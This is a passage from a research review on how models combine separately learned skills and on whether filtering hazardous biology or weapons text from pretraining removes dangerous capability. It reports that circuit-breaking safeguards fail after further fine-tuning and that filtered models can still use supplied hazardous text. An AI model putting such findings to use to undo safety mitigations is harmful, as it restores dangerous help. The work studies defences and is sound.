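| 16 | 50% | About 940 | 90% |
| 24 | 75% | About 625 | 100% |

The best-performing models saw each combination only a third as often as the worst-performing ones. At 25% coverage, results varied widely between training runs, so 38% is a rough average. Tests with 5,000 and 10,000 pictures showed the same pattern, and adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve results.

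Results for other pairs of skills were mostly similar. When models had to draw a given number of objects in a given color, the accuracy of the count on missing combinations was 38.2% at 25% coverage and 37.7% at 50%, then rose to 97.4% at 75%. Color accuracy rose from 79.9% at 25% coverage to 99.9% at 75%. These gains may not be due to coverage alone, because the total number of pictures and training steps also increased with coverage in this part of the study.

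The fraction of combinations that models need to see seems to shrink as the number of values grows. In further tests with up to eight shapes and 16 colors, accuracy was 100% whenever each shape had appeared in an average of six or more colors. Six of 16 colors is less than 40% coverage, and six of 1,000 would be 0.6%, if the pattern held that far. Real data contain only a tiny fraction of all combinations, so composition would be of little use if models always needed to see three-quarters of them. Both the number of colors per shape and the total number of combinations predicted accuracy better than coverage did, but the researchers tested only 12 settings, too few to tell which mattered more.

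For a forecaster, the number of different things that each component of a harmful output appears with may be more informative than the component's own count or the percentage of all combinations that appear in the data. A component that occurs a million times in one setting may be harder for a model to reuse than one that occurs a thousand times across many settings.

### What breaks composition when coverage is high

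Coverage didn't help when the components interfered with each other. In the same study, models asked to draw a set number of a given shape did badly on combinations missing from training, even at 75% coverage, with 10.0% accuracy on shape and 46.4% on count. They were perfect on the combinations they had seen. In 79% of the drawings, objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. Each model had learned to draw the shapes and to draw several objects, but not always to keep the objects apart, which depends on both shape and count.

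Size and shape interfered for another reason. A triangle and a circle with the same size setting fill different areas, so a model has to take shape into account to learn what "size 12" looks like. At 75% coverage, the models drew the right size only 72.3% of the time, and two-thirds of the errors were triangles of one size, drawn about 8% too large.

Components can also become entangled because the training data never separate them. In one of Okawa and Lubana's tests, the only small shapes in the data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Training it further on one of the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes overwrote what the model had learned before.

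*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical condition for when a model can overcome such interactions. For example, a model that has never seen a peacock eating rice can still learn what a peacock looks like from other pictures of peacocks, and how a beak picks up rice from pictures of chickens. Under the theory's assumptions, a model can handle a new combination if each interaction the combination needs appears in some training example, even if no single example contains them all. The data can meet this condition more easily when fewer parts affect one another.

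By this reasoning, deleting every example of a harmful combination may have little effect if harmless examples still show how its parts interact, but it could work much better if no other examples show this.

Composition also fails when the requested value is outside the training range. The image generators trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew in-between sizes correctly 96.8% of the time, but sizes outside the range only 51.5%. They usually drew a radius of 24 correctly but failed at 27 and above. For positions well outside the trained area, accuracy fell to 29.7%. Models trained on images of two to seven objects drew the right number 52.5% of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine.

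Increasing the data from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures within the same range produced no improvement beyond the normal variation between runs. A model with 14 times as many parameters did better on average with positions and counts but not with sizes or rotations.

A value outside the training range can also reduce accuracy on components whose values are within range. A model trained on size, position, shape and color was perfect on combinations missing from its training data as long as every value was in range. When the requested position was outside the trained area, the model never placed the object correctly and its accuracy on shape fell to 32%, though color was unaffected.

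Some failures of this kind depend on a model's random starting point. Of ten models trained on the same arrows and differing only in that starting point, four could draw arrows at angles well outside the trained range with almost no error, while three failed badly near the angle farthest from it. All ten performed almost identically on angles within the range, so ordinary tests would not have distinguished them. To assess a harmful output that depends on an unusual quantity or condition, an evaluator would therefore need a proxy task that goes equally far beyond the training data. Even then, a failure in one trained model would not rule out success in the next.

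## Language models that join separately learned facts and skills

Experiments with small models can't show how easily a large language model combines separately learned facts or skills, because the large model may already have learned a great deal about combining things from pretraining on trillions of words. To test this ability directly, researchers *fine-tune* a pretrained model, which means training it further, on invented facts or skills. They know that no example in the added data combines these facts or skills, although they usually can't check what the model saw in pretraining.

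### A hidden city

A developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may still leave hints about it scattered across many documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a missing fact from such hints. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another city at least 2,000 kilometers away. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometers. They added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorized.

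Many places lie 16,900 kilometers from Sydney, so that distance alone can't identify a city, but distances from three cities are generally enough to locate a point on the globe. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models what City 50337 and the other invented names stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning and without any of the distances in the prompt.

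The researchers called this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the evidence is in the training data rather than in the prompt (the context). They tested it on five tasks, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| Hidden information | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The real city behind an invented name | Distances and directions from known cities | Right city named 56% of the time |
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Single coin flips | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities leaned the right way in 22 of 24 cases |
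| An arithmetic function, such as adding 14 | Single inputs and outputs | Correct definitions for most simple functions, but trouble with ones that both multiply and add |
| Which two functions produced the data, with no names to identify them | Groups of three inputs and outputs | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables are odd or even | 80% average probability on the correct values |

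GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them, and essentially failed on the tasks about cities, coins and variables. This suggests that the models inferred the hidden information during training, rather than recalling the examples and working it out when asked.

The city result shows less than it may seem to, because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new name to it. If a developer removes all trace of a dangerous fact, the model may have no familiar answer to attach the hints to. The functions are a better test of this, and the models did well even on unusual ones such as adding 883. But a few inputs and outputs determine a simple function, just as a few distances determine a location. Hints about an arbitrary measurement may not narrow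 down its value in this way.

The models also had thousands of clean examples about each hidden fact, whereas real hints would be fewer and mixed with irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They took GPT-4's better results as a sign that the ability may improve with scale, but wanted more careful experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

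### From a description to a name

*Abduction* means inferring the best explanation for an observation, for example inferring from a wet lawn that it rained. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can do this with explanations that appeared only in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these behaviors but contained no examples of them.

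The researchers then gave the models a conversation in which their own earlier replies were in German, and asked for their name. GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no earlier replies. GPT-4o did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of them.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which more and more of the words began with vowels. A version that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while a version without that training took all seven. A description in the training data can therefore make a behavior easier to train later, even if no document demonstrates the behavior. The experiment tested only one invented habit in one model, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is.

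### Two-step questions

A model can answer "On which river does Dante's birthplace stand?" by combining two facts, that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence stands on the Arno. The question doesn't mention Florence. If many training documents mention Dante and the Arno together, a model could answer from that association without combining the facts. A correct answer is better evidence that the model combined them when the question's subject and answer rarely appear together in the training data, or when researchers invented one of the facts.

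The hidden cities meet this condition. Treutlein and colleagues asked the models which food is common in each city, offering foods from neighboring countries as the wrong answers. The models had to link each invented name to a country and that country to its food, and no fine-tuning example mentioned food. The models gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

Joining two newly learned facts was harder. Models beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one hidden function to the result of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting two functions, even though fine-tuning had included such combinations of other functions.

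Earlier research fits this pattern. According to the review by Imran and colleagues, larger models are better at applying a single fact from their training data, but models struggle to chain several. However, Treutlein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues that examined models' internal activity and found evidence of several-step reasoning even when the models didn't write out the steps. It is often unclear whether a correct direct answer involves separate steps. GPT-4o might have inferred "answers in German" and then looked up the name, or the German might have activated the associated word "Pangolin." Imran and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot whether it is named after an amphibian, which takes a further step that association alone wouldn't supply.

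Written reasoning makes it easier for a model to answer two-step questions, such as which river flows through Dante's birthplace. Once the model has written "Dante was born in Florence," it only has to recall which river flows through Florence. Without written reasoning, it has to find Florence and use it within the same internal computation. A forecaster predicting direct answers may therefore need to count documents that mention both Dante and the Arno, while one predicting answers after written reasoning should count documents about each fact. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer correctly about 81% of the time with written reasoning, even if no document mentions Dante and the Arno together.

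Similarly, filtering out every training document that connects the first and last items may stop a model from answering directly but still let it work through the steps in writing. The fine-tuning experiments here used OpenAI models from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do without written reasoning.

Written reasoning works only if the model divides the problem correctly. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found it crucial that models recognize that a task combines basic skills and match each one to the right step. Models can learn to do this in post-training, but researchers disagree about how.

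### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Skeptics argue that this only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Their main evidence is that a trained model's advantage over the original often shrinks when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. If the skeptics are right, an evaluator can sample the original model many times to estimate what later training would bring out, but that estimate could be far too low if reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

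Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change strings of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the string. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, and fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 8B model until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then used reinforcement learning on some of the functions and tested the model on compositions of the others. A two-function problem might be func_2(func_16(x)), where the model must apply func_16 to x and then func_2 to the result.

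Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two-function problems and was near zero on problems with three or more functions. Practice on two-function problems, by contrast, raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never practiced on problems that long.

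The training method also mattered. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model repeatedly on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, it solved only 15% of new two-function problems, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

The errors help explain the improvement. Before practice on pairs, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for instance by applying one function and stopping. Afterward, it never did this, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. The model had been writing out its reasoning all along, but it hadn't been breaking the problem into the right steps.

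Yuan and colleagues also compared the models when each had many attempts at a problem. On easy problems, the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank as attempts increased, as the skeptics had observed. On five-function problems, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Someone who sampled the original model a thousand times would therefore have missed much of the ability that training on two-function problems could add.

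The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 − 14 + 18). A model that had learned the basic arithmetic for Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on composed string functions, and none on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same practice in composition but without the basic Countdown training failed completely, so skill at composing didn't make up for missing basic skills.

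### Two results that point the other way

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on the two skills in each pair separately, then tested it on problems that required both. For example, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

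Training greatly improved some individual skills, raising accuracy on one kind of geometry problem from 13% to about 80%. But accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by a few percentage points at most, and for the polynomial example it didn't rise at all. The two pairs of skills that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these pairs with a similar one greatly reduced the gain, and replacing both often eliminated or reversed it. Sun and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning can help models combine skills only when the skills are closely related and well practiced.

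However, not all of the skills were well practiced. Accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model that still fails most problems of one kind is unlikely to solve harder problems that include them. The test was also unusually demanding, because the researchers deliberately chose combined problems that the model couldn't solve by applying one skill and then the other. The string functions, by contrast, are applied one after the other.

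In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on an unfamiliar form of arithmetic in which symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrapped around after 10. In some problems, the model had to carry out a series of operations, and in others, it had to undo them to find an unknown starting number. A composed problem chained several of these, with each answer used in the next part.

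They fine-tuned one version of the model on only single problems and another on a mixture that included two-part problems. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially. The other had learned the component skills but didn't improve at all. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning can extend a model's existing ability to combine skills but doesn't create that ability. They acknowledged that this was in tension with the string-function results.

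### How much of the disagreement is real?

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate training on single skills from training on combinations. He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The tasks used data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer, such as lists and trees. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations brought little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations.

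The table compares these experiments. The third column covers only examples that the researchers added, not any from the models' earlier training.

| Task | Reinforcement learning on | Composed examples added beforehand | Result on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | Single functions | None | Near zero with three functions |
| String functions | Two-function problems | None | About 30% with three functions |
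| Mathematics | Two skills separately | None | Usually little or no gain |
| Data structures | Single operations | None | Little or no gain on mixed sequences |
| Data structures | Sequences of operations | None | Large gain |
| Symbol arithmetic | Problems with three to five parts | None | No gain |
| Symbol arithmetic | Problems with three to five parts | Two-part problems | Substantial gain |

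Practice on single skills did little for composition in all three experiments that tested it. The mathematics result therefore doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues, who suggested this explanation themselves. The results do conflict on whether practice on combinations works when the model's earlier fine-tuning included no composed examples. It worked for string functions and data structures, but not for symbol arithmetic.

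A difference in starting difficulty could explain this. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because there is no success to make more likely. Take two hypothetical success rates. If a model solves 10% of two-part problems, a group of 16 attempts, the number Yuan and colleagues used, will include at least one success about 81% of the time. If another model solves only 0.1% of longer problems, a group of eight attempts, as in *Select and Improve*, will include one less than 1% of the time. The symbol-arithmetic model started with problems of at least three parts, so it may have had too few successes to learn from. Repeating the experiment but training the model on two-part problems first would test this explanation.

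The models' earlier training may also matter. The symbol-arithmetic model was much smaller than the string-function model and had spent 20 passes on a narrow set of 2,048 examples. Llama 3.1 had probably seen many nested functions in computer code during pretraining, so neither experiment shows what happens in a model that has never been trained on composition. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) controlled the earlier training by pretraining a model from scratch on chains of symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning then merged basic steps into new, shorter procedures, and the model solved problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even when given many more attempts. But this depended on whether pretraining had organized the basic steps into procedures that later training could compress.

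These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can build combinations that are very rare in the original model's attempts, as long as the components are sound and some composed problems are within reach. Skeptics are right that this depends heavily on earlier training, but many failed attempts by the original model do not establish a limit on what further training can do.

### New arrangements of familiar operations

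A model may solve a longer problem by repeating a familiar procedure more times, without combining skills in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown puzzles to separate the effect of length from that of new combinations. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, but in one experiment they removed every puzzle built around the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The original model could write expressions of this form but very rarely used them in the right puzzles. Through reinforcement learning on the other patterns, it learned to use the missing ones correctly, starting with the three-number pattern.

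The models also improved on puzzles larger than any they had practiced on. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, models of all three sizes solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

Difficulty depended on how the operations were combined as well as how many there were. The smallest model was right 88% of the time when it wrote an expression that divided one pair of numbers by another pair, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). The second kind requires a model to choose division before it has worked out the divisor. The gap was smaller for the largest model, at 91% against 80%. Two tasks that use the same component skills can therefore have different success rates, and a forecast based only on those components would miss the difference.

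Structure also mattered in the data-structure tasks. In the hardest version, the model had to carry out several separate lines of work and merge the results. Models trained only on the individual operations quickly fell to near-zero accuracy as problems grew. Training on whole problems improved accuracy a great deal, but it still dropped sharply with problem size.

Developers can give models practice in composition without new source material. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) made harder mathematics problems by linking existing ones. In one example, the answer to the first problem is 7, and the second problem contains the number 1. The combined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model must solve the first problem to find Y, which it needs to solve the second. A set of 12,000 problems has about 144 million ordered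 pairs, and the researchers used about 199,000 of them.

This uses problems that have become too easy for the model to learn from. During ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set, a model with 4 billion parameters soon solved about 75% of the problems on every attempt. The next table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on original problems | Trained on linked problems |
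|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 23.9% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 29.8% |

Most of the gain remained when the researchers used only 12,000 linked problems, so it didn't come mainly from having more of them. The smallest model reached 26.3% when it trained on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three. The 30-billion-parameter model's large gain is less convincing because, with ordinary training, it scored well below the 14-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the comparison run went badly. The linked problems may also have helped simply because they were harder, so the tests don't isolate the effect of composition.

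### Different abilities from the same pretraining data

Written reasoning and post-training can greatly change what a model can do without changing how often anything occurs in the pretraining data. The software around a model, which developers call a *harness*, can also extend what the model can do. It can divide a task into parts, send them to the model one at a time, pass each result to the next step, and run a search engine or other tools. Researchers have begun to study harnesses as a source of composition in their own right, as in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026).

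The string-function results suggest how much a harness could add. After practice on single functions only, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right but almost none of the three-function ones. Suppose a simple program gave it the innermost function first, then passed each result back to it with the next function. If the errors were independent, the model would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), more than double the 30% it achieved after practice on pairs. The true figure would probably be lower, because some functions lengthen the string and the model had learned on short ones, but a few lines of ordinary code might still make up for the model's failure to combine functions.

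A harness like this works only if someone knows how to divide the task into steps. That is trivial for nested functions, but it may be the hardest part of designing an experiment or finding a new software flaw. In those cases, the model has to plan the steps, so practice in composition matters more. He and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their result extends to models that use software tools, where practice on individual tool calls didn't reliably prepare a model for tasks that needed several.

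A forecast based on pretraining counts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what later training the model will receive, how much reasoning it will write out, and what software it will have. The forecast can also go out of date, as Llama 2's low Skill-Mix scores did, when further training gives the model practice on harmless combinations of skills.

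## Removing dangerous knowledge from training text

In a data-filtering experiment, researchers remove a real subject from the training text, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything. This is the reverse of fine-tuning experiments, which add invented facts and skills to a model's training. On the strict frequency view, the new model should lack ability in the removed subject, while on the composition view it may still have that ability if the remaining text covers the components.

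Filtering rarely shows which of the two predictions is right. A program that recognizes dangerous documents by their technical vocabulary also deletes harmless documents that use the same words, so it removes many of the component concepts as well as the text that combines them. Under both views, the ability should vanish after such a broad deletion. The abilities that the filtered models kept are more informative, as is whether larger models recovered more.

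### Filtering hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens, used in a separate final phase, had a larger share of specialized and instructional text.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. In tests, it caught about 98% of the hazardous documents, but in the more varied of two test sets, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. With this stage added, the filter removed 5.0% of the data in the final phase instead of 9.4%. Even the most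 compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a proxy. The questions cover background knowledge related to biological threats but are not dangerous in themselves. A model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing without this knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. In one, they dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. In the other, they gave the model no list of choices and compared the probability it assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question.

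| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

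The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but they scored 9 to 12 points above chance when the choices were shown, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Some of that margin probably reflects test-taking skill. The researchers also trained filtered models on false biology documents, expecting scores to fall, but they often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

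These results support the frequency view, but the test favored it. The keyword list came from the same collection of papers that the question writers had used, so the filter targeted the text that contained the answers. Most of the questions also ask for facts, which is where the frequency view is strongest. The experiment does not show whether a filtered model could plan a procedure whose steps appear in ordinary textbooks.

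The table contains one small piece of evidence against reconstruction. Using the two-stage filter throughout gave nearly the same hazardous-biology scores as using the keyword list alone, even though the two-stage filter left more general biology in the training data. A model might have used that extra biology to work out the missing answers.

### How long the gap lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on papers of the kind the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. According to a summary by O'Brien, the filtered models' scores could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

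Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so the result shows that brief exposure doesn't restore the missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to learn it. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover subjects besides biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

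The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The two methods produced similarly low scores on ordinary tests. But when the researchers trained the models further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The circuit-broken models had still contained the knowledge, which was largely absent from the filtered models. An evaluator can't detect this difference just by asking questions, and a forecast that ignores it will be wrong once someone adapts the model.

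### Missing facts and intact skills

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. A nonexpert would find each question hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract.

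The frequency view can explain this if the forecaster counts facts and skills separately. The answer to a question about a particular experiment may appear in only a handful of papers, so deleting them brings its count close to zero. But a model learns to find answers in a passage from almost every kind of document, including recipes and court reports. Removing 8% of the documents barely reduces its exposure to that skill, and no filter aimed at biology could reduce it much more. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that, for trivia questions, including a relevant passage in the prompt made up for facts that were rare in training.

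However, finding an answer in an abstract is easy. The test does not show that a filtered model could read a set of papers and design or correct laboratory work, which may require background knowledge that the filter also removed. It also does not show how much such a model would help someone who wanted to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model a search tool can also use the tool directly. The model adds danger mainly when it can find, understand or combine sources that the person couldn't.

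Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the supplied abstracts, but none of the safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtered models' ability to use supplied text could be useful when a model stays on the developer's own computers. The developer could connect the model to a restricted library only for approved scientists.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

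Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. If a document about water-saving farms contains one sentence about food poisoning, a document filter must either delete the whole document or keep that sentence. A token filter can remove the medical content and keep the rest.

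A small classifier used context to identify medical tokens, since "virus" is a medical word in one document and a computing word in another. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaced them, which removed them from the input as well. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text and compared them with models trained on the full text.

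They expressed the effect as a *compute slowdown*. Let C be the computation used to train the filtered model, and let C′ be the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. The slowdown is

C / C′.

With token removal, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Since the computation for these models grows roughly with the square of their size, these fractions correspond to unfiltered models with about 20 million and 330 million parameters. The token-filtered model would probably need more than 7,000 times as much computation to match the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model, because its loss on medical text falls more slowly as computation increases.

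Loss changes slowly with computation, so a large slowdown can correspond to a moderate change in loss. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation and the exponent is chosen only for illustration. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then correspond to a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss about 19% higher.

Filtering also made the models worse at answering medical questions, which confirmed that the effect went beyond predicting medical vocabulary. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A language model graded answers to open-ended health questions and rated them at least ten times less correct after token filtering. One response described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria." Scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

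The difference between 7,000 and 30 suggests that even small amounts of text left after filtering matter a great deal. A document filter misses medical sentences in documents about other things, and models learn from those sentences. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering more aggressively can compensate for a poor classifier, but the model loses some of its other abilities.

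### Narrow filters and partial ones

Anthropic tried filtering with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models of an undisclosed "medium" size, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

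1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The drop is well outside the 0.4-point margins of error, and the researchers found no significant loss in their tests of harmless abilities. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the result is limited evidence of how filtering would affect a more knowledgeable model.

The experiment also shows that a filter's effect is hard to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on labeled test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suggest this happened because the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web text.

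A result from OpenAI seems to contradict the idea that removing training data on a subject makes a model worse at it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous text from the pretraining data of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. The paper compares it with o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction in biology data. The two models performed similarly on general tests, so if the reduction had a large effect, gpt-oss-120b should have done worse in biology, but it did about as well.

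The log-linear rule from the counting studies predicts that halving the amount of text on a subject will have very little effect. If a tenfold change in the count changes the score by 10 percentage points, halving the count lowers it by about three (10 × log₁₀ 2). Other differences between two commercial models could easily mask a gap that small. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering brought no easy gains, which is fair for a reduction of this size. But their comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a developer removes nearly everything, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

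### Do larger models fill the gap?

When O'Brien posted the summary of *Deep Ignorance* online, a reader objected that a capable model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general science and from fragments in news reports and fiction. The reader argued that preventing this would require damaging the model's general reasoning. The experiments in which models identified hidden cities from distances show that models can make such inferences in simple cases.

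Rathi and Radford found that filtering slowed larger models more, whether it removed documents or tokens. It would have slowed them less if larger models increasingly filled gaps in the way just described. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They mainly aimed to confine sensitive knowledge to removable parts of a model, but for comparison they also removed virology from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind those trained on all the data.

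This is good evidence that models can't easily reconstruct removed knowledge. A larger model learns more from the virology in its data, and its better general knowledge didn't make up for losing that text. But the comparison is with an unfiltered model, which also improves with size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones.

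Filtering can set a larger model back more, relative to its unfiltered twin, and still leave it more capable in the filtered subject than a smaller filtered model. Suppose a small filtered model performs as well in that subject as its unfiltered twin did after 20% of the twin's training. A larger filtered model, trained with 100 times the computation, matches its own twin after only 5%. If the small model's full training counts as 1 unit of computation, the small model has the equivalent of 0.2 units of training in the subject and the larger model has 5, roughly 25 times as much. A safety evaluator needs to know whether a model can give dangerous help, which depends on its absolute ability.

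Experiments on models with 1.8 billion or even 5 billion parameters can't settle whether a model could reconstruct the removed knowledge, because models of that size are poor at the reasoning this would require. Rathi and Radford couldn't get useful results from question-answering tests on their smaller models, since even those trained on unfiltered text did too badly. None of their models had the reinforcement learning or long written reasoning that helps later models combine what they know. Loss on medical text is also a poor measure of reconstruction. It depends mostly on how well a model knows the names and phrases that medical writers use, so a model could work out a correct treatment in plain words and still predict a medical article badly.

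Larger models may also learn more from what the filter misses. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues let through about 2% of hazardous documents in tests, which amounts to a fiftyfold cut in frequency. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing falls with model size to the power of 1.152. If that held here, the threshold would fall fiftyfold in a model about 30 times larger, since

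50^(1/1.152) ≈ 30.

A model with roughly 200 billion parameters could then learn from the text left after filtering what the 6.9-billion-parameter model learned from the full text. This is a rough extrapolation from small models and invented biographies, and it assumes that the larger model is trained on enough text for each fact to appear repeatedly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) provides some support, although it studied filters for quality rather than safety. It found that sufficiently large models extract useful information from very noisy data.

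Rathi and Radford also suggest that the benefit of filtering might grow with scale at first and then shrink, once models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses or from documents they find with a search tool. In another post, O'Brien predicted that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would stop working as models improved.

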